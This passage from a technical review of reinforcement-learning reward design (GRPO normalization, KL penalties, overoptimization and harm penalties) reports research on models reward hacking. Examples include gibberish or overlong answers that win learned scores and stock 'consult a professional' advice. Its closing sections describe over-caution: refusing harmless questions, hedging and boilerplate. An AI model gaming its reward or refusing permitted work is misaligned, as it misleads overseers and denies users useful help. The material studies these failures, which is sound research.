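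Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but this does little to stop tiny gaps from producing large advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant of 0.0001, with which a gap of 0.001 still gives the leading answer an advantage of about 1.9.

The division also caps the effect of large differences. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that in a group of eight answers, if one answer's score falls without limit while the rest stay within a fixed range, its advantage approaches −2.47 and each of the others approaches +0.35. Training therefore discourages a catastrophically harmful answer no more strongly than one that scored slightly worse than the rest of its group. Any mildly harmful answers in the group get almost the same encouragement as the safe ones.

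Lowering the penalty weight λ doesn't help if the answers are equally helpful. Their total scores then differ only by λ times the difference in their harm scores, and the division cancels λ. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in language models trained as agents with a small extra reward for predictions at each step. Training collapsed at all three weights tested, across a tenfold range, and the size of the advantages showed no trend with the weight.

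In the invented example used earlier for the reliability ratio, the noise in the harm score had a standard deviation of 0.6 both among acceptable answers and in a group that ranged from harmless to dangerous. After the division, it is 0.95 among the acceptable answers and 0.29 in the mixed group, so the noise has more than three times as much effect among the acceptable answers, where the score is least informative.

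### Does removing the division help?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, rewards answers that are both good and different from the model's other answers to the same prompt, but they also trained models on a quality score alone. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on 10,000 prompts from real users, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring them with a learned reward model.

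| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.9% | 48.74% | 52.57% |
| Win rate in creative writing, Arena-Hard | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The first measure is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. The last is the average number of meaningfully different answers the model gave when asked the same thing repeatedly.

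Removing the division improved quality, as expected if the division had been magnifying noise. But removing it recovered only 0.20 of the 3.20 distinct answers lost in training, or about 6 per cent, so noise amplification explains little of the lost variety. Even without noise, training can narrow a model's answers by favouring whichever kind scores highest. A consistent bias in the reward model would also narrow them, with or without the division.

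The division mattered more when the reward favoured variety. With DARLING's combined reward, removing the division raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49. But Li, Zhang and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and removing the division also changes the size of the updates, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of noise.

In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this problem "illusory advantage". A reward model gives several images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores turns the small gaps into strong preferences.

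Other results give less support for removing the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that it made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports the same for a model with one billion parameters. Four variants of the algorithm reached average accuracies between 49.7 and 53.7 per cent, although each run lasted only 80 steps.

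The kind of reward helps to explain these results. If eight answers are each scored 0 or 1 and do not all agree, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can't magnify differences much. Finer-grained scores have no such minimum. Li, Jiang and colleagues used Reddit replies to train models to recommend films and other items. When the reward was the share of people who had suggested a title, the division could make one vote out of 40 count as much as all 40. One such run became unstable, but in runs that also controlled the length of the lists, the division raised recall by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points on a small model. They conclude that extreme amplification is a worst case. Harm scores are also fine-grained, so they are closer to these vote shares than to right-or-wrong marks.

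The experiment closest to safety comes from driving. *Plan-R1* (2025) trains a model to plan a car's path and scores each path from 0 to 1. Groups that included unsafe paths had more widely spread scores than safe groups, so dividing by the standard deviation reduced the weight of the prompts that mattered most for safety. *Plan-R1* replaced this division with a fixed scaling factor. Removing the division without replacing it would have shrunk the advantages by at least half, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above one half. A KL penalty tuned for the larger advantages would then have dominated training.

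### What takes over when the differences are small?

The KL penalty can also dominate when a prompt's answers all earn similar rewards. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models trained for tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied across attempts at the same problem but is much the same from one problem to the next.

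Developers often monitor variety with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is for a given prompt. Entropy doesn't detect template collapse, because the reasoning for each prompt can remain unpredictable even when it doesn't depend on the prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues instead tested whether they could match each piece of reasoning to its prompt. They calculated how probable the reasoning was under every prompt in the batch, and counted how often the true prompt gave the highest probability. If the reasoning didn't depend on the prompt, this would happen only by chance, about once in 64 times for a batch of 64 prompts. In their runs, this measure fell well before task performance did.

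Their explanation starts from a bound on how strongly rewards can change the model. If the algorithm subtracts the group average but doesn't divide, then for each prompt

size of the reward-driven update ≤ C × √(variance of the rewards for that prompt)

Here C measures how strongly the probabilities of the sampled answers respond to changes in the model's parameters. As the rewards become more alike, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a small reward that many developers add to keep outputs unpredictable, don't shrink with it. Both apply to every answer, whatever the prompt asks. When the researchers sorted prompts by reward variance, the reward-driven part of the update grew with the variance, while the part from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same.

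To test whether low reward variance causes the damage, the researchers trained four Sokoban models, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the models solved 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 per cent of the puzzles, and their reasoning became steadily harder to match to the prompts.

To address this, the researchers skipped low-variance prompts. In each round, they ranked the prompts by variance and kept the highest-ranked ones until these accounted for 90 per cent of the total. This raised success on Sokoban from 12.9 to 23.6 per cent. Keeping every prompt but using only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each raised it to 16.8 per cent. But with GRPO, filtering lowered success on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, by 3 percentage points in one run and by 5 in another, where all the prompts had similar variance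 and filtering mostly discarded useful data.

These results suggest that a model learns little from prompts whose answers barely differ, which supports ignoring small harm differences between acceptable answers. But a harm penalty that levels off also removes reward differences between those answers. If all the answers to a prompt are acceptable and about equally helpful, the KL and entropy terms mainly determine how the model changes. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, which may be what a developer wants if the starting model already answered such prompts well. The entropy bonus makes the answers less predictable without making them any better.

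A linear penalty would keep the rewards further apart, but that would not necessarily give the model more to learn from, because noise also raises reward variance. On FrozenLake, filtering prompts by reward variance stopped helping once at least 80 per cent of the environment's behaviour was random, because high variance no longer identified the informative prompts. Noisy harm scores could make a prompt look informative in the same way. Skipping the whole update for such a prompt, including its KL and entropy terms, would avoid both problems.

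Removing the division from GRPO involves a similar trade-off. It stops noise in closely matched groups from being scaled up to full size, but it also gives the KL and entropy terms more influence relative to those groups. In the RAGEN-2 experiments, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division and an adjustment for answer length, solved 23.2 per cent of FrozenLake problems, compared with 70.9 per cent for ordinary GRPO. The two did about equally well on the other three tasks.

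### Clipping before or after the division

The order of operations decides whether a penalty that levels off still does so after GRPO has rescaled it. Suppose four answers are equally helpful and all acceptable, with harm scores of −4, −7, −10 and −15. If the developer applies the penalty first and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Harm score | Linear penalty | Bounded penalty, K = 10 | Rectified penalty |
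|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.07 | −1.50 | 0 |
| −7 | −0.43 | +0.43 | 0 |
| −10 | +0.21 | +0.53 | 0 |
| −15 | +1.28 | +0.54 | 0 |

The bounded penalty is almost flat over this range, subtracting 0.18 points from the first answer and less than 0.01 from each of the others. But the division enlarges these differences until the first answer has the lowest advantage possible in a group of four, lower than under the linear penalty. The rectified penalty avoids this because it gives the acceptable answers exactly the same penalty, and the division can't enlarge a difference of zero.

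This example is extreme because the answers are equally helpful. If their helpfulness scores differed by several points, those differences would determine the standard deviation, and a penalty of 0.18 would stay small after normalization. A developer who wants a smooth penalty could also set a minimum for GRPO's divisor. With a minimum of 1, the first answer's advantage under the bounded penalty would be −0.13.

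Clipping harm scores after normalization does not work, because once the group average has been subtracted, zero no longer separates acceptable answers from harmful ones. In a group with harm scores of −2, −9, −9 and −9, every answer is acceptable, but the first has a normalized score of +1.5 and is penalized even if the penalty applies only to positive values. The same penalty would miss the last answer in a group scoring +9, +9, +9 and +2, where every answer is harmful, because its normalized score is −1.5.

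The effect of this noise also depends on whether the algorithm combines helpfulness and harm before or after normalizing them. *PAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, normalizes the parts of its reward separately. If a developer did this with an unclipped harm score, normalizing would scale its noise up to the size of a real harm difference, even when the answers differed widely in helpfulness. Clipping the harm score at the limit before normalizing would prevent this among acceptable answers.

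### When every answer ties

If all the answers in a group have the same total score, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no training signal for that prompt. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If each answer is scored right or wrong and is right with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Using measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44 per cent of prompts would be silent with groups of eight.

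Ties become more common as a model improves. In *PAPO*, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent during training, as accuracy levelled out. A harm penalty that is zero for every acceptable answer also produces more ties as the model improves. If 95 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable, about 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no harmful answer, so the penalty has no effect on them. If 99 per cent are acceptable, that share rises to 92 per cent.

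Such a tie doesn't weaken harm reduction, because these groups contain nothing to correct, and the helpfulness score can still rank the answers. But GRPO then divides by the spread of the helpfulness scores alone, so it magnifies small errors in those scores instead.

Developers could break ties with a second score, but this helps only if that score is informative. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. They compared several ways of restoring differences between the answers and averaged the results over eight tests.

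| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO plus a reward-model score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| GRPO plus a score for unusual reasoning | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| GRPO plus deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The reward-model score helped somewhat, but the score for unusual reasoning left both models worse than ordinary GRPO did. Adding real failures to the group worked best. If harm training behaves similarly, a developer whose model rarely produces harmful answers would gain more by finding prompts that still elicit them than by ranking acceptable answers with an unreliable harm score.

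### Correcting random errors

Random errors in rewards slow learning even if they don't push it in the wrong direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) studies right-or-wrong rewards from a checker that accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right answer with probability b. These errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − a − b. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training still improves on the starting model but ends at a lower success rate than it would with correct rewards, because the KL penalty keeps its full strength while the reward signal weakens.

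Their tests on school mathematics problems used the version without the division. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 per cent accuracy with correct rewards, 69.4 per cent with error rates of 10 and 20 per cent for a and b, and 48.4 per cent with rates of 40 and 50 per cent.

Their correction subtracts a from each reward and divides the result by 1 − a − b, which makes the average reward correct. It raised accuracy to 71.2 and 56.3 per cent in those two cases. It also helped with a real reward model that rejected 39 per cent of correct answers and accepted 2 per cent of wrong ones. With that reward model, Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent.

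Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, because adding a constant to all the scores in a group or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary, rather than by the observed standard deviation.

The experiments correct for the checker's errors using one pair of error rates for all prompts. The correction can restore the average strength of the signal, but it doesn't identify which answers the checker got wrong. A cost model that consistently favours a particular phrase would still favour it after the correction.

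### Which errors do no damage?

Some errors in a reward don't change what a model learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises. In the simplest version of the analysis, training changes an answer's logit, a number that determines the answer's probability, at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's advantage.

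Two kinds of error therefore usually have little effect. One is an error in how far below average an answer scores when training starts, because such an answer generally doesn't gain probability anyway. This error can matter if the answer was in fact the best one. The other is an error about an answer that the model almost never gives.

By this analysis, errors about acceptable answers deserve more concern than errors about how bad a very harmful answer is. In the worked example about cleaning products, with a linear penalty and λ = 1, the four answers' totals average 11.75. The frank answer totals 12, so training slightly favours it. If the cost model scored it at −3.5 instead of −4, its total would fall to 11.5, just below the new average, and training would discourage it. The unsafe answer totals 6, and a two-point error either way would leave it well below average. With a rectified penalty,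 the half-point error would change nothing.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to revise the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version ignores mistaken rankings in which all the worse answers score below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The revised test usually predicted which reward models would lead to the most improvement better than the ordinary test did, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4. The theory covers a single prompt and a simplified model trained with exact gradients.

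A scoring error can help training when it lowers the score of a mediocre answer that the model already gives often. If such an answer scores above average, training can concentrate on it and take arbitrarily long to reach a better but rarer one. In one experiment, each of Qwen3-1.7B's answers had two requirements to meet. When the model initially met one much more often than the other, giving half credit for meeting only one sometimes taught it just the easier requirement, while giving credit only for meeting both taught it both. In other cases, half credit worked better.

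For a model that already refuses often, a refusal to a harmless question is a mediocre answer of this kind. It is acceptable and common but less useful than a frank reply. A linear harm penalty gives the refusal extra credit, which makes training more likely to stall with the model still refusing.

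## Does pushing a score past its useful range cause reward hacking?

Pushing a score past its useful range often causes reward hacking when the score measures general quality. In several experiments, training kept raising a learned score after the answers had stopped improving, and in the worst runs the answers became useless. There is less evidence about harm scores, but in one experiment a model trained to be harmless began telling people to consult a doctor, a psychologist or a lawyer.

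Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as the consistent biases that cause steady drift.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as training raises a proxy score, which is a stand-in for true quality. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and counted its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

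Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the change in true quality followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α controls the early gain in quality and β controls the later loss. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and returns to its starting level at about 55. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Adding a KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

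*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They selected or reweighted finished answers instead of running reinforcement learning. The largest achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By their theory, ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence before overoptimization becomes a risk.

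Simple random noise can't explain why quality falls. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each point of apparent gain corresponds to a fixed fraction of a point of real gain, called the reliability ratio. At the ratio of 0.1 used earlier for acceptable answers, only a tenth of any fall in the harm score is real, but true harm still goes down.

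Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

Noise can also make true quality fall as the score rises, if the noise is larger for some answers than for others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for unusually good or bad answers, but for ordinary ones, between −1 and 1, it adds an error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. These figures imply that answers scoring above 1 have an average true quality of about 0.74, while those scoring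 above 3 average only about 0.34, because nearly all of them are ordinary answers with a large positive error. Selecting on a cost model's score could therefore backfire in this way even if the model's errors didn't favour any kind of answer.

### Can training stop at the peak?

If quality peaks at a certain score, a developer could find that score and aim for it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation.

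They used two scores. METEOR measures how closely the model's line matches one that a person wrote, allowing for synonyms, and the intent score checks whether it does the same job, such as asking a question. They trained models on one score at a time and tracked a separate evaluation, the average of six automatic measures of wording and variety. They call the score at which this evaluation peaks a proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, and aiming for that pair worked better.

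They then compared five ways of training:

| Main goal | Rule for the two scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a weighted sum of the scores | None, apart from a limit on KL divergence | Worse than the best two |
| Get close to both targets, with fixed weights | None beyond the goal itself | Worse than the best two |
| Stay close to the starting model | Each score at or above its target | Nearly the best, but intent drifted past its target |
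| Stay close to the starting model | Each score equal to its target | Best at the end of training |
| Raise a weighted sum of the scores | Each score at or below its target | Unstable |

The last three use Lagrange multipliers. In the version that holds each score at its target, a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it goes too high. In the version with only a minimum, the multiplier can fall towards zero, but nothing pushes a high score back down. The version with only a maximum rewards the scores and then penalizes them for rising, and its multipliers swung back and forth. It also had a different main goal from the two best versions, so the experiment doesn't show that a maximum is worse than a minimum in general.

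The exact targets mattered. When they were set 10 per cent too low, the model improved faster at first but had a lower final evaluation. When they were set 10 per cent too high, training put too little weight on keeping the model close to its starting version and pushed the scores past their useful range. A developer would need a good estimate of where that range ends, and finding one took repeated checks against the true measure.

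Moskovitz and colleagues chose their six measures to produce overoptimization and did not try to match human preferences. Their results show that constraints can hold a score near a known peak, but not how common such peaks are.

A rectified harm penalty resembles the version with only a minimum because it lets harm scores fall well below the limit, as they did under RePO. Holding harm scores at a target would be dangerous because it would reward an answer scoring −10 for becoming more harmful until it reached the edge of the acceptable region. Capping refusals on harmless prompts, as Hounie and colleagues did, discourages excessive caution without rewarding harm.

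### A fixed ceiling and a moving one

Fu and colleagues compared reward shapes using a score for overall quality. They trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the better answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the starting model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change. The win rates below are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test marked out of 10.

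| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Answer length compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.00% | 4.56 | 1.0 |
| Unshaped score | 0.10% | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.00% | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 4.82 | 1.7 |
| Min-max, rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 66.98% | 4.88 | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 70.81% | 5.06 | 1.3 |

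A win rate of 0.10 per cent means the model lost almost every comparison. When a user asked one such model for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of grand technical phrases. Another model, trained on a different dataset, described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas.

The reward model's scores imply a probability that an answer is better than the starting model's. This probability roughly matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 80 per cent, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference score. Beyond that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality.

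A fixed ceiling, min(R, 5), reduced reward hacking, while clipping around a running average did not. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but judging from the formulas, the reason may be that the clipping window rises with the model's average score. Suppose scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the window ends at 3. When training has raised the average to 3, the window ends at 4. An answer slightly above the current average therefore always earns more than an average one. The fixed ceiling stays at 5, so raising an answer's score beyond that earns no extra reward.

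Min-max rescaling also changes with the scores, yet it worked well. It divides every difference by the range of scores seen so far. If that range is 10 points, one extra point adds only 0.1 to the reward, which makes the KL penalty ten times stronger relative to the reward. In a separate comparison, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the win rate. The sigmoid also shrinks differences, since its slope never exceeds one quarter, so some of its advantage may come from a relatively stronger KL penalty rather than from levelling off.

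A longer run gives better evidence for letting the score level off. During a second pass through the data, the min-max model's win rate fell, while the sigmoid model's stayed high.

The log-sigmoid curve also levels off, but at a higher score in this experiment. Fu and colleagues centred it on the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, and the sigmoid on the scores of typical answers. Above their centres, the two curves flatten at almost the same rate. Below its centre, the log-sigmoid's slope approaches 1, so the incentive to raise scores stays strong until answers reach a higher score. That may be why the model trained with it had a win rate below 50 per cent, although it beat the starting model on MT-Bench.

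The peak win rate in training was not much higher with the sigmoid than without it, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment could have done nearly as well. The sigmoid mainly kept the model good for longer, which made the exact stopping point less important.

### Why the benefit shrank under GRPO

Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps PPO mainly by stabilizing its critic, a second network that learns to predict rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, which distorts the advantages and can lead to damaging updates. When Gemma2-9B was trained with PPO on the unshaped score, its win rate fell to zero, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable. GRPO has no critic, so it benefits less from the sigmoid.

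The paper supports this explanation with a theorem that limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler and stronger argument is that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above one quarter, not counting the KL terms added to it.

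GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably matters too, because it undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening, as it does with a bounded harm penalty. If five answers score 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8 points above the reference, the best one's advantage is +0.95 with the sigmoid and +1.26 without it.

The results under GRPO were mixed. With the unshaped score, Llama 3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent late in training, while with the sigmoid-shaped score it ended near 62. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the unshaped score, at 84 per cent versus 81.

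### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

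The proof relies on a model that behaves almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. The new model gives such answers with probability 10/t, which raises its average score by at least 10. With t = 1,000, one answer in 100 is extreme and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 100,000, one answer in 10,000 is extreme and the KL divergence is about 0.002. The model can therefore gain a large reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model.

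If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the same strategy would produce a KL divergence of about 10 at both values of t. Such a tail is light enough for the KL penalty to limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. They suspect that quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors and quality were not independent.

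The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and a gain of about 0.02 points. The theorem is therefore a warning about what could happen. The tests covered quality scores, not cost models.

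With a linear harm penalty, the risk comes from extremely low harm scores. If the cost model wrongly gave some odd phrase a score of −10,000, a model that used the phrase once in 1,000 answers would lower its average harm score by 10, an extreme case of safety compensation. A rectified penalty prevents this because it treats a score of −10,000 the same as a score of 0.

The score has to level off for each answer individually. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the average reward does not help, because a few extreme scores can bring the average to the flat part of the curve. The KL penalty then pulls the rest of the model's behaviour back to where it started.

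Limiting a reward can also hide real differences. If a stock-trading system's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the system gets the same reward for a huge profit or loss as for one at the limit. A limited harm penalty may likewise fail to separate serious harms from even worse ones, which is a reason to flatten the penalty only at the safe end.

### A model that exploited a harm score

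Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on a harmlessness score alone. The score came from a 220-million-parameter reward model trained on half of a set of 42,000 comparisons. They evaluated the results with two larger models that were not used in training.

As training with the raw score moved the model away from its starting point, its answers to different questions became more alike. The researchers sorted the answers by topic and found that most advised the user to talk to a therapist, a lawyer or some other professional. Anthropic researchers had noticed a similar pattern in 2022. The log-sigmoid reward made this advice much less common, and both judges preferred the resulting models at every level of KL divergence.

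Advice to see a doctor is usually harmless, so the harm score was not obviously wrong, unlike the high quality scores for gibberish in the other experiments. The model had found a kind of answer that scored well on almost any question, and no helpfulness score counteracted it.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together. They compared the sum of the two log-sigmoid rewards with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. The log-sigmoid rewards did better throughout, and their lead was largest at high KL divergence, where reward hacking was worst.

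The lead at low KL divergence, where the models had little opportunity for reward hacking, has another explanation. With the transformed rewards, a very high harmlessness score can no longer make up for an unhelpful answer. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough on each measure, and another has a 45 per cent chance on helpfulness and a 99 per cent chance on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total. If the two judgements are independent, the chances of being good enough on both measures are 81 and 45 per cent, and the transformed rewards favour the first answer by that ratio, about 1.8 to 1.

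This protection depends on the reference answer. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference. In the worked example about cleaning products, the refusal scores −15 and the frank answer −4. The frank answer is therefore 11 points above the reference, where the penalty still applies almost full pressure. With a weight of 1, the frank answer totals −3 and the refusal about 0.3. A curve centred on a refusal removes most of the reward for being more cautious than a refusal, but it still pushes acceptable answers towards refusing.

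### Do results for quality scores apply to harm scores?

Cost models probably have weaknesses similar to those of reward models, because both are the same kind of network trained on the same kind of comparison. Their useful range may also end early, since Meta's safety model for Llama 2 ranked pairs of safe answers only a little better than chance.

Pushing a harm score too far, though, is likely to cause different damage from pushing a quality score too far. No single answer is excellent for every question, so a model that over-optimizes for quality can end up writing gibberish. But a refusal or stock advice is a harmless reply to almost anything, so over-optimizing against harm should mostly make answers less useful, not more dangerous. A test that measured only harm would miss that loss of usefulness.

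Peng and colleagues' results are weak evidence that continued pressure also makes the harm score less trustworthy. For both starting models, the cost model rated a larger share of answers safe than GPT-4o did, by about 20 percentage points. After training with Safe RLHF, which keeps rewarding lower scores below the limit, this gap was 39 points for Alpaca-7B and 31 for Llama 3.2-3B. After RePO, which doesn't reward lower scores below the limit, it was 24 and 23. The wider gap after Safe RLHF could mean that the models had learned to exploit the cost model's errors, but the cost model and GPT-4o rated answers to mostly different prompts. On Llama 3.2-3B, the gap also grew to 29 points under SACPO, which uses direct preference optimization. GPT-4o's safety ratings rose under every method, so none of these models had passed the point where more training makes answers less safe.

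Levelling off the harm penalty can't stop a model from hacking the helpfulness score. It may even encourage hacking, because helpfulness then mainly determines which acceptable answers score highest. The worst failures in these experiments came from quality scores with no upper limit, so a developer who levels off the harm penalty may need to level off the helpfulness reward too, as Wang and colleagues did.

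## Does continued harm reduction make models bland or over-cautious?

Training against harm has made some models over-cautious. The clearest cases are assistants that Anthropic and Meta trained in 2022 and 2023, some of which refused harmless questions or answered them with stock advice. Harm training is a weaker explanation for another common complaint, that a model gives much the same answer every time. In open models that researchers have traced through training stage by stage, most of that sameness appears before reinforcement learning starts.

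### Four kinds of blandness

Complaints about bland models mix up four faults, which can occur separately:

| Fault | On the question about cleaning products | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to name the dangerous combinations | Share of harmless requests declined |
| Hedging | It answers vaguely, or mostly with warnings | Ratings of how useful the safe answers are |
| Stock phrases | It uses the same opening or advice as in its answers about locks, diets and loans | How often a phrase recurs across different prompts |
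| Loss of variety | It gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks | Differences among repeated answers to one prompt |

The last fault hardly matters for a factual question, but it does for stories, advice and contested opinions.

Refusal rates depend on what counts as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that searching answers for stock phrases misjudges refusals, and instead uses two AI judges from companies other than the tested model's developer. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. A response with one useful sentence and six warnings therefore isn't counted as a refusal, so a model can hedge heavily and still have a low refusal rate.

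Hedging has no standard measure, but a rating scale can capture some of it. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave 5 to a safe and very helpful answer, 3 to a safe but unhelpful one, and 1 or 2 to one that broke the safety rules. The open model Falcon and a Llama 2 chat model each broke the rules on roughly 4 per cent of prompts designed to provoke harm. Falcon's average rating was much lower than the Llama 2 model's because many of its short answers scored 3.

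Whether a model's output appears more or less varied after training can depend on how variety is measured. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with stories from a fully trained version. The trained model scored higher than the base model on varied wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower on varied meaning (0.20 versus 0.54).

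### Anthropic's early assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that many models from early in the project gave the same exaggerated, over-cautious replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The paper attributes this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A 52-billion-parameter model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harm scored near the top of the range covered by the harmlessness comparisons, where the scoring model had few examples to learn from. Its answers to ordinary requests still scored well within the range of the helpfulness data.

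Anthropic's data collection contributed to the model's over-caution. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and it is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise harmful requests. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Better data and a better balance of prompts can therefore reduce over-caution even if the penalty never levels off.

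Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with an AI's. A language model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a feedback model picks the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The resulting assistant almost never evaded a question, but over-training made its answers harsh or filled them with boilerplate. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version correctly said no and explained why, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

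An older assistant in the same paper, trained on human labels, seems to have been pushed past the range where its harm score was useful. Late in training, it began to lose comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and they suspect that the model was becoming more evasive. Meanwhile, an automatic rating of absolute harm on 64 prompts kept improving.

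*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) includes one model's answers to the same questions at five points in training. The model was trained on AI judgements of which answers were best for humanity, with no helpfulness data. Asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality at the start of training and argued for it more carefully after 100 steps. After 250 steps it replied that it could not answer such questions. After 400 it recommended consulting family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counsellors, and after 500 it offered mental health resources.

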